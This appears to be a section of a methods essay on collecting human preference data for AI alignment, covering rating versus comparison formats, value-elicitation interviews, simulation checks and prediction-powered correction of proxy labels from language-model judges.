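Some PluriHarms annotators gave very different scores to prompts that differed only slightly in wording. One gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to nearly the same request in different technical language. On prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of paired scores were more than 30 points apart. But there were only three such pairs of prompts, and no annotator scored an identical prompt twice, so the data can't separate the effect of wording from people's ordinary inconsistency. This is why the pilot described above repeats the old wording for half of its respondents.

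The choice between ratings and comparisons also affects how much experts agree. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared paintings in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's answers into rankings and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

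For each aspect, an expert made 612 comparisons but gave only 50 ratings, so mistakes had more chance to average out in the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage even when the number of judgements was equal. Unlike a rating, though, a comparison can't show that an answer about a drug is safe enough to give a patient, only that it is safer than another answer. The paper combines the two by taking the order from the comparisons and the scale from ratings on which the experts agreed closely. Its subject is art, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to AI responses, and greater agreement doesn't prove that the experts' judgements are better.

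A format can also collect people's predictions of how others will answer. *SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) asked 1,152 online workers to order countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, and most of its formats included such predictions. With them, researchers can use the "surprisingly popular" method, which favours answers that are more common than people expected. Suppose 60% of people think that the United Kingdom has more inhabitants than Vietnam, but the average prediction is that 80% will think so. Vietnam then gets 40% of the votes when people expected 20%, so the method correctly picks Vietnam.

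The researchers assigned formats at random, so the comparison between them is fair. The table covers four of the seven formats that included predictions when participants saw five items at a time. It gives Kendall's tau, averaged over the three subjects, between the true order of 36 items and the order recovered with one standard voting rule.

| Participants' own answer | Their prediction of others' answers | Votes alone | Votes and predictions |
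| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top choice | Top choice | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Full ranking | Top choice | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Top two, unordered | Top two, unordered | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Top three, unordered | Full ranking | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Ranking all the items took more work than choosing two, but it recovered less of the truth when the prediction covered only the top choice. A study designer could easily have assumed that the full ranking would recover more.

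These questions have right answers, but most questions about values do not, so an opinion on abortion isn't correct just because it is more popular than people predicted. Predictions of other people's answers can still be useful in research on values if they are kept separate from participants' own views. Yao and colleagues did this by having participants answer once for themselves and once as they thought their community would. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same, so when a question doesn't make clear whose view to give, the responses can mix the two.

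### What a choice expresses

To find out why people prefer one response to another, Yao and colleagues used written feedback from PRISM rather than from their own participants. They selected conversations about values or controversial topics and had a language model sort the reasons people gave for their preferences. People could give several reasons, and 55.7% of the feedback mentioned helpfulness, 29.5% factual accuracy, and only 11.4% agreement with the person's values. The share mentioning values did not rise steadily as the chosen and rejected responses differed more in the values they expressed. It was 5.7% for the most similar quarter of pairs, 15.5% and 13.9% for the next two quarters, and 10.4% for the most different.

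These figures count what people wrote down, so they don't measure how often values affected a choice. Someone who calls an answer about abortion "helpful" may mean that it took their side. For a more direct test, researchers could show people pairs of answers that differ only in the value expressed, and check whether people with different values choose differently.

The same answer can also come from different values. In Re3Culture, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first stressed accurate and verifiable information, while the second stressed public safety and social order. A model trained only on their answers would have no information about which reason to apply to a new case, such as a true report that might cause panic.

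Yao and colleagues therefore asked participants to rank the values relevant to a situation before writing an answer to it. A language model judged 95.3% of the answers to be consistent with the person's ranked values. When the researchers swapped each person's top two values, the figure fell to 84.5%, so the order matters somewhat, but most answers fit either order. Part of the consistency may also come from the procedure, since people wrote their answers just after ranking the values.

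A general questionnaire was a poor substitute for asking about specific situations. It predicted which of two values a person would rank higher in a given situation only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The situations were not typical, though, because a language model filtered the candidate questions for signs of cultural difference, and participants kept only those they considered important, realistic and distinctive of their culture. This is a good way to find revealing questions, but it probably makes the cultures look more different than they would in everyday chatbot use.

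Open questions let people raise points that no pair of responses contains. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed PRISM participants' 1,500 short statements about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by truth. Some wanted facts from reliable institutions, some wanted to see all sides and decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular claims that they thought others were suppressing. Labelling one response "more truthful" would hide these differences.

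Other requests conflicted. Of the 15% who mentioned how human an AI system should seem, 57% wanted it to be more human and 33% wanted the opposite. People also attached conditions, such as avoiding aggressive language unless the user asks for it. A single choice between two responses can't show that someone wants one behavior by default and another on request.

Answers to open questions also need testing. PRISM's question invited people to say how the system should adapt to different contexts, and gave professional help and storytelling as examples. Many answers distinguished between professional and casual or storytelling settings. People may already have had this distinction in mind, or the question may have suggested it. Asking the question without the examples would show which. The statements averaged only 40 words, so people may hold values they didn't think to mention. Two people who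 coded a sample of the statements agreed only moderately on which values the statements contained (a kappa of 0.49), so the percentages depend partly on who codes the answers.

### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose an instrument that replaces the comparison of responses with an interview. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a choice, and that matter to them beyond the choice itself. Their procedure is called Moral Graph Elicitation:

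1. A participant picks one of three questions for a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and the third asks about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what a good answer should take into account. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made or people they admire.
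3. GPT-4 summarises the conversation in a "values card", which lists what to pay attention to. The participant can edit it.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
5. If most agree, the second value ranks above the first in that context. The links between values form the moral graph.

PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, then finds the leading values for each context. It counts indirect support, so if people judge value B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, the votes for B also help C.

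The researchers tried this with 500 Americans who were representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes. The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 links. One value that participants endorsed, "Informed Autonomy", was the one mentioned most often by people who said they had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the PageRank order as more people voted. The paper presents this as a sign that the process can find relevant experience without selecting experts in advance, but it is a single example.

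About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. The researchers also ran the voting method from Collective Constitutional AI with equivalent samples, and their own process scored higher on every legitimacy question they considered relevant.

Most of these results come from Klingefjord and colleagues judging their method by their own six requirements for a good alignment target, which include legitimacy and resistance to manipulation. They often did this by asking participants what they thought of the method just after using it. Participants' approval matters if the aim is a process they accept, but a person can approve of a values card even if another interviewer, or the same one a month later, would have produced a different card. Repeating some interviews with another language model would show how much the cards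 depend on GPT-4.

The stories need a similar check, because GPT-4 wrote them to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. The paper acknowledges that a convincing story might sway participants. The team could show one group a story about someone moving from value A to value B, and another group an equally persuasive story about moving from B to A. If most people in both groups say the person became wiser, they are responding to the stories rather than the values.

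One of the paper's tests is also hard to interpret. Participants saw values from their own scenario mixed with values from the other two, and selected those that would be wise to apply. They chose 38.2% of the values from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. It could also occur if the values were so agreeable that people accepted them in any scenario. Adding a few values that clearly don't belong would help distinguish these explanations.

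The study did not evaluate a trained model. The paper describes how the graph could supply labels for training and includes a conversation with GPT-4 prompted to follow the relevant cards. It states that it was not yet known whether users would prefer a model trained on the graph.

### Planting answers to test the analysis

Researchers can legitimately use synthetic data to test an instrument by planting a known answer and checking whether their analysis recovers it, although this does not test the respondents.

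Suppose the team's 300 pilot respondents repeat 82% of their choices between two responses when asked again. This could happen if 20% of them have no views and repeat half their choices by chance, while the rest repeat 90% of theirs (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 82%). It could also happen if everyone has views and repeats 82% of their choices. The team can simulate both populations before collecting any data, and will find that the overall average cannot distinguish them.

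The spread across people can distinguish the two populations. If each person answers the same ten questions twice, about 13% of the first population will repeat five choices or fewer, compared with about 2% of the second, or roughly 38 people versus six in a sample of 300. The team can therefore use the simulation to decide which result to look at and whether ten questions are enough. The calculation assumes that some people have no views on any of the questions, so the team should also simulate people who have views on only some of them.

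Jason Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used simulated data to find out how large an effect could appear by chance. The study put 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or loss of memory, to eight AI models in five question formats. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. The key result was the share of the differences between models that depended on the format:

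Share = V(format) / [V(format) + V(stable)]

V(format) is the variance from changes in a model's ordering of the outcomes between formats. V(stable) is the variance in the part of the ordering that all formats have in common. The share was 87.6%.

Hung then simulated data with the same design but no effect of format, so the true share was zero. The estimates were often well above zero, and 5% of them exceeded 36.5%, probably because the method replaces negative variance estimates with zero, so chance can push the share up but never below zero. The measured 87.6% is far above the range that chance would usually produce. A result of 30% would have fallen within that range, though it might have looked like a substantial effect without the simulation.

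The subjects were AI models, so the 87.6% can't be used to estimate how much format affects people. The same method would work with human respondents, including the calculation of how many formats a study needs. The reliability of a model's ordering of outcomes across the five formats was 0.348, where 1 would be perfect. The ratio of stable signal to noise was therefore 0.348/0.652, or 0.53, which is about 0.107 per format. A reliability of 0.80 needs a ratio of 4, or about 38 formats. If a human pilot gave a similar result, it would be better to find out why the formats disagree than to write 33 more.

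Planted answers can also test how a study chooses its questions. Active learning uses a person's answers so far to pick the next question, so that a few questions reveal as much as possible. It relies on the person having stable views, answering without much noise, and weighing considerations in roughly the way the statistical model assumes. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested it on simulated people who broke these assumptions. In some settings, active learning did no better than picking questions at random, or did worse. It remained useful when the departures were small, so before relying on it, a team would need to ask some real respondents the same questions again to check how consistent their answers are.

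## Correcting proxy labels with a small human sample

A pilot with real respondents may yield only a few hundred usable judgements, while a proxy can label thousands of pairs in an afternoon. A team can use the human judgements to show that the proxy's labels resemble them and then rely on the proxy alone, or to measure the proxy's error and correct for it.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls the first approach heuristic validation and the second statistical calibration. The paper is about language models replacing participants in behavioural experiments, but Hullman says the same conditions apply when a model labels texts, in a discussion under her blog post *Validating language models as study participants*.

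### Why resemblance is not enough

Researchers who rely on resemblance usually show that a model reproduces some known human results, then use it on related questions for which they have no human data. In one review of 156 published experiments that Hullman and colleagues discuss, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, which a researcher who checked only the known effects would have missed.

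Direct substitution is safe only if two conditions hold. First, the test questions, and others like them, must not have been in the model's training data, or the model may do well on the test because it has seen the answers. Second, the model's errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing. High accuracy does not guarantee this, as the earlier example of a proxy biased towards long answers shows.

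A proxy can match people's verdicts on 90% of each of two chatbots' answers and still produce a 20-point gap in approval rates where people's verdicts show none. This happens if all its errors on one chatbot are wrong approvals and all its errors on the other are wrong rejections. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels with 90% accuracy biased an estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

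To confirm the second condition, a team would need the human judgements that the proxy is meant to replace. Resemblance is therefore more useful for deciding what to study than for reporting a result. Even for that purpose, relying on it is risky when effects are small. In one set of simulated social situations, such as two people bargaining over a mug, a language model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

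Statistical calibration can work with an inaccurate proxy, as long as humans judge a large enough sample of the same pairs to measure the proxy's error.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind. The method takes the proxy's average on a large set and subtracts the proxy's average error, estimated on a smaller set that people have also judged. The paper calls this error term the rectifier.

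Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, that controls how much the proxy counts. For an average such as a win rate, the estimate is

human mean + λ × (proxy mean on the large set − proxy mean on the human-labelled set)

The two proxy means in the brackets estimate the same quantity, so any constant bias cancels. The remaining difference suggests how the human-labelled pairs differ by chance from the large set. If the proxy chooses model A less often on the human-labelled pairs than on the large set, those pairs were probably a little unfavourable to A, and the formula raises the human figure slightly. With λ = 0 the proxy has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the original method.

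Suppose people and a proxy both judge 200 pairs of answers from models A and B, and the proxy alone judges another 10,000. People prefer A in 54% of the shared pairs. The proxy chooses A in 61% of the shared pairs and 62% of the large set, and it disagrees with people on 30% of the shared pairs. These figures imply the following counts:

| | People prefer A | People prefer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
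| Proxy chooses A | 85 | 37 |
| Proxy chooses B | 23 | 55 |

The team could report any of four estimates of how often people prefer A.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy alone | 62.0% | 0.5 | 61% to 63% |
| People alone | 54.0% | 3.5 | 47% to 61% |
| Correction with λ = 1 | 55.0% | 3.9 | 47% to 63% |
| Correction with λ = 0.39 | 54.4% | 3.2 | 48% to 61% |

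The proxy alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred on the wrong value because the proxy chooses A seven percentage points more often than people do on the same pairs. From the proxy alone, the team would have announced a clear win for A. The other three intervals all include 50%, so the human data do not yet show which model people prefer.

With λ = 1, the correction makes the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. The proxy's mean on the 200 shared pairs also varies by chance, and when the proxy disagrees with people so often, much of that variation has nothing to do with theirs. *PPI++* gives the weight that minimises the standard error:

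λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

Here Y is 1 if people prefer A and 0 otherwise, f is defined the same way for the proxy, and n and N are the sizes of the two sets. People and the proxy both chose A in 42.5% of the shared pairs, so the covariance is 0.425 − 0.54 × 0.61, or 0.0956. The variance of f is 0.61 × 0.39, or 0.238. Dividing 0.0956 by 1.02 × 0.238 gives about 0.39.

At that weight, the result is as precise as one from about 236 human judgements, so the 10,000 proxy labels add as much precision as about 36 more human judgements would. If people really do prefer A 54% of the time, it would take about 600 human judgements for a 95% interval to just exclude 50%. The correction would reduce this to about 510.

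Experiments in *PPI++* show the same pattern with real data. In a telescope survey where an image classifier was very accurate, the untuned and tuned methods estimated the share of spiral galaxies almost equally well. On 1,596 satellite observations of the Amazon, the tuned method did better than both the human labels alone and the untuned method, which did worse than the human labels once most of the observations had been labelled.

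### What the correction assumes

The human-labelled pairs and the large set have to come from the same source. The simplest way to do this is to choose the full set of pairs first, then randomly draw the ones that people will judge. If the team had people judge only short answers because they are quicker to read, it would measure the proxy's error on short answers and apply it to long ones.

Some pairs can have a higher chance of being sampled than others, provided the team knows the chances. The team might send people 10% of the contested pairs but only 1% of the rest, then give each judgement on an uncontested pair ten times as much weight. Hullman and colleagues describe a version of the correction for such samples, and another for volunteers, who may be unrepresentative. The second version relies on a good model of how the volunteers differ from everyone else, or of how people's answers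 depend on the features of each case.

The team must also not build the proxy with the same human labels it uses to correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method is valid only if the predictions were made independently of the data used for the correction. Suppose the team tries 50 prompts for a simulated annotator and keeps the one that best matches the 200 human judgements. The chosen prompt will probably match those judgements better than it matches new ones, so the correction will be too small.

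The team could set aside some human labels for choosing the prompt, but that leaves fewer for the correction. When the proxy has to be trained on human labels, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses all of them for both training and correction. It splits the labels into parts, trains on all but one part, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The paper reports more precise results than a single split gives.

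### How many human labels a proxy can save

How much proxy labels reduce the need for human labels depends on ρ, the correlation between the proxy's choices and people's. With unlimited proxy labels, giving them the best possible weight multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²). The table applies this formula to 200 human judgements, assuming that people and the proxy each choose A half the time.

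| Pairs on which proxy and people agree | Correlation | 200 human labels are worth at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.2 | 208 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 238 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 313 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 556 |

Collecting more proxy labels can't make up for a weak correlation with human labels. In the example with 10,000 proxy labels, adding a million more would make them equivalent to 37 human labels instead of 36.

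Disagreement among people also limits how much a proxy can help. If each person picks the more popular response 74% of the time, as in the earlier example, even a proxy that always identifies that response could make the 200 human labels only as informative as about 260. In her blog post, Hullman similarly expects smaller gains from simulated survey participants than from models that annotate texts, because people's survey answers are usually noisier than their labels for texts. Preference labels may be closer to survey answers, since annotators often disagree.

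A further limit applies when a model judges answers as right or wrong. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in 2024 that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, if a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the judge might also get 10% of them wrong. The judge's mistakes do the least damage if they all fall on questions the model got right. Even then, the judge would fail 20% of the answers, and half of those would be correct. The squared correlation between the judge's marks and the human labels would be 0.44, so 200 human labels would be worth 360 without the judge, a multiplier of 1.8. As the model's accuracy approaches 100%, the multiplier approaches two.

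This limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. It doesn't apply when the judge is clearly more accurate than the model, and it assumes that each question has a right answer. When preferences have no right answer, the correlation still limits this kind of correction.

Gains with real participants have been modest. In one study reported by Hullman and colleagues, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The resulting estimate was as precise as one based on at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another group used 100 human responses from large social surveys and gained up to 14%. Better models might increase these gains, but the variation in people's own answers limits how much.

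With gains this small, the price of proxy labels matters. In AlpacaFarm, a simulated label cost about a fiftieth as much as a human one, so the proxy labels in the example would cost as much as 204 human labels but be worth only 36. A smaller set of 1,000 proxy labels, plus the 200 on the shared pairs, would be a better buy, costing as much as 24 human labels and worth about 30. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that proxy labels cost a tenth as much as human ones, and at that price even the smaller set would cost more than it is worth. If the proxy agreed with people 90% of the time, however, the full 10,000 would be worth more than 300 human labels, which exceeds their cost at AlpacaFarm's price.

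### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A corrected average isn't enough when a team needs a label for every item. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether a model can do the labelling. The test requires at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

1. Leave out one annotator.
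2. On each item, compare how well the model and that annotator match the remaining annotators. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is greater than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε, which allows for the model's lower cost.
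5. Repeat this for every annotator, adjusting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model does at least as well as an annotator on 75 of 100 items, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 80. With a margin of 0.15, the model does not win, because a result this good could too easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07). With a margin of 0.20, it wins (p ≈ 0.01). The team should therefore choose the margin before seeing the results.

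On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, at least one of six language models passed with some prompting method, though not necessarily most of them. A team that tries many combinations of models and prompting methods and picks the best should test its choice again on new items.

The original test compares annotators one at a time, so each must label enough of the items. This rarely happens with preference data, where many people contribute a few judgements each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement among the labels falls. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. If agreement among people is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and may rise to 0.66 when the model's label is included.

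Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%) with the default prompts, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each combination. The test often needed only about 100 items. Omar and colleagues recommend it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgement for the model to preserve.

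Both tests give more rigorous evidence of resemblance, but they still measure only resemblance. The proxy that produced a false 20-point gap between two chatbots could pass, since its labels match people's 90% of the time. A model can also pass while disagreeing with a small group, because most of the labels in the comparison come from people outside it. For studies of differing views, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group. That requires several labels per item from every group, which is expensive if the groups are small.

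### A check on 50 pairs

Many studies validate a simulator far less thoroughly. *PanicToCalm* (Lee, Min et al., 2025) trained a chatbot to help people during panic attacks, when recording real conversations would be ethically and practically very difficult. GPT-4o played a client in distress and scored the chatbot's candidate replies for empathy and clear direction. The replies with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair. The simulated client also judged whether the chatbot should move on to the next stage of the conversation, which produced a second kind of pair. The team trained the chatbot with DPO on 19,103 pairs in total.

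To check the simulator, three experts each chose the better response in 50 of the pairs. Their majority choice matched the simulator's in 44 pairs (88%). The paper gives no confidence interval, but a standard 95% interval runs from 76% to 94%. If the 50 pairs were a random sample, the experts' majority would reverse the labels of between 1,100 and 4,500 training pairs.

The experts also agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.415 (interval 0.21 to 0.62) on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some majority choices were therefore probably two votes to one, and other experts might have chosen differently. The pairs should also have been easier to judge than average, because each combined the reply the simulator ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest. An 88% match on such pairs doesn't indicate how well the simulator would distinguish between two good replies.

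Experts in the check also judged which response was more appropriate, whereas the simulator played the client. A counsellor can approve of a breathing exercise that a frightened person cannot follow. Only people who have had panic attacks could provide evidence about whether the exercise can be followed during one, and even they would be judging from memory.

Lee and colleagues had six people, including clinical experts and people with lived experience, compare the finished chatbot with three others. The evaluators clearly preferred it overall to two of them. Lee and colleagues also describe it as consistently preferred to GPT-4o, but that overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The evaluators did find it more directive than GPT-4o and better at closing a session. This comparison is more useful evidence about the chatbot than the 88% match because it evaluates what training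 produced.

The number of pairs a validation needs depends on which errors it has to detect. If the true match rate is near 88%, about 160 pairs would measure it to within five points and about 450 to within three. But a random sample of 50 pairs would include, on average, only two or three from a group that makes up 5% of the data, such as clients with a heart condition. That is too few to reveal that the simulator always fails on that group. A team that already suspects such a problem should sample those cases deliberately.

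### Checks that need no large human sample

Before paying for human labels, a team can check for proxy labels that would be wrong no matter what people think. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes such checks for models that simulate the opinions of groups.

Their first check is whether a model's estimates are arithmetically consistent. If the model estimates that men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 out of 6 and women rate it at 4, its estimate for men and women together must lie between 2 and 4. A stricter version also requires the combined estimates for every claim on a topic to imply the same proportion of men and women. If the estimates for one claim imply a population that is 90% men and those for another imply 20%, the simulated averages do not describe any single population.

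The second check compares the simulated differences with those researchers already have good reason to expect. Men and women should not differ over whether "A circle is round" is harmful, but Neumann and colleagues expected them to differ over claims about abortion. When researchers are less sure what to expect, they can base their expectations on a small survey.

None of the nine language models tested passed all the checks, which used 160 claims that fact-checkers might have to prioritise. On four divisive topics, only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt gave a combined estimate between the two groups' estimates for at least 80% of the claims. One version of GPT-3.5 estimated a gap between men and women of 3.42 points on abortion claims and 0.45 points on the obvious claims. GPT-4 estimated no gap on the obvious claims, but almost none on abortion either (0.07 points). Fine-tuning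 on a small human survey, or adding human answers to the prompt, generally brought the estimates closer to expectations but did little to make them more consistent.

Some failures of the arithmetic check are less serious than others. If a model rates a claim at 3.0 for both men and women, a combined rating of 3.1 falls outside the range of the two group ratings, though the error is tiny. The check is most informative when the simulated groups' ratings are far apart.

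Passing would also be weak evidence of accuracy. A simulator that estimates an average of 2 for men, 4 for women and 3 for everyone is consistent, even if both groups actually average 5. A simulator could even pass the check against expectations by reproducing a stereotype that the researchers share. These checks make it easy to reject a bad simulator before a study, but a team still needs human answers before accepting one that passes.

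### Where the correction stops

A corrected estimate describes how the people who supplied the human labels answer the question they were given. If the 200 judgements came from American crowdworkers who had to pick a winner, the corrected 54.4% estimates how often such workers would pick A when required to choose. The correction doesn't remove their own preference for longer answers. Random inconsistency in their answers makes the estimate less precise, and a badly worded question can bias both the human mean and the corrected estimate.

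The correction can also be right on average but wrong for every group. For example, if users are split evenly between younger and older, and the proxy overstates support for A by 14 points among younger users only, the average error is seven points. Subtracting seven points from both groups' figures would leave the younger group's figure seven points too high and the older group's seven points too low. The team therefore needs a separate human sample for each group it wants to report on. It also needs one for each new pair of models, because the error measured on A and B may be quite different when C replaces B.

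Correcting an estimate also does not repair a model already trained on the proxy's labels. The team may know that the proxy chooses A seven points too often, but not which of the 10,000 labels people would reverse. At the disagreement rate in the shared pairs, people would reverse about 3,000. If the proxy chose those labels because it favours long answers, a model trained on them will still learn to write long answers, however accurately the team corrects the win rate.

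In principle, the team could build the correction into training. *PPI++* applies the same idea to the loss:

loss on human labels + λ × (loss on proxy labels for the large set − loss on proxy labels for the human-labelled set)

On average, this equals the loss that human labels for every pair would give. The method works well for models with a few parameters, such as a Bradley–Terry model whose scores depend only on length and politeness. A reward model built from a language model has billions of parameters. Because the last term is subtracted, such a model could memorise the 60 shared pairs on which people and the proxy disagree, then lower the total loss without limit by giving those responses ever more extreme scores. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* develops a correction meant for training language models.

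Training also changes the language model's answers. Once they differ from those in the original pairs, the error measured on the human-labelled sample may not apply to them. The team would have to draw a new sample from the trained model's answers and ask people to judge it.
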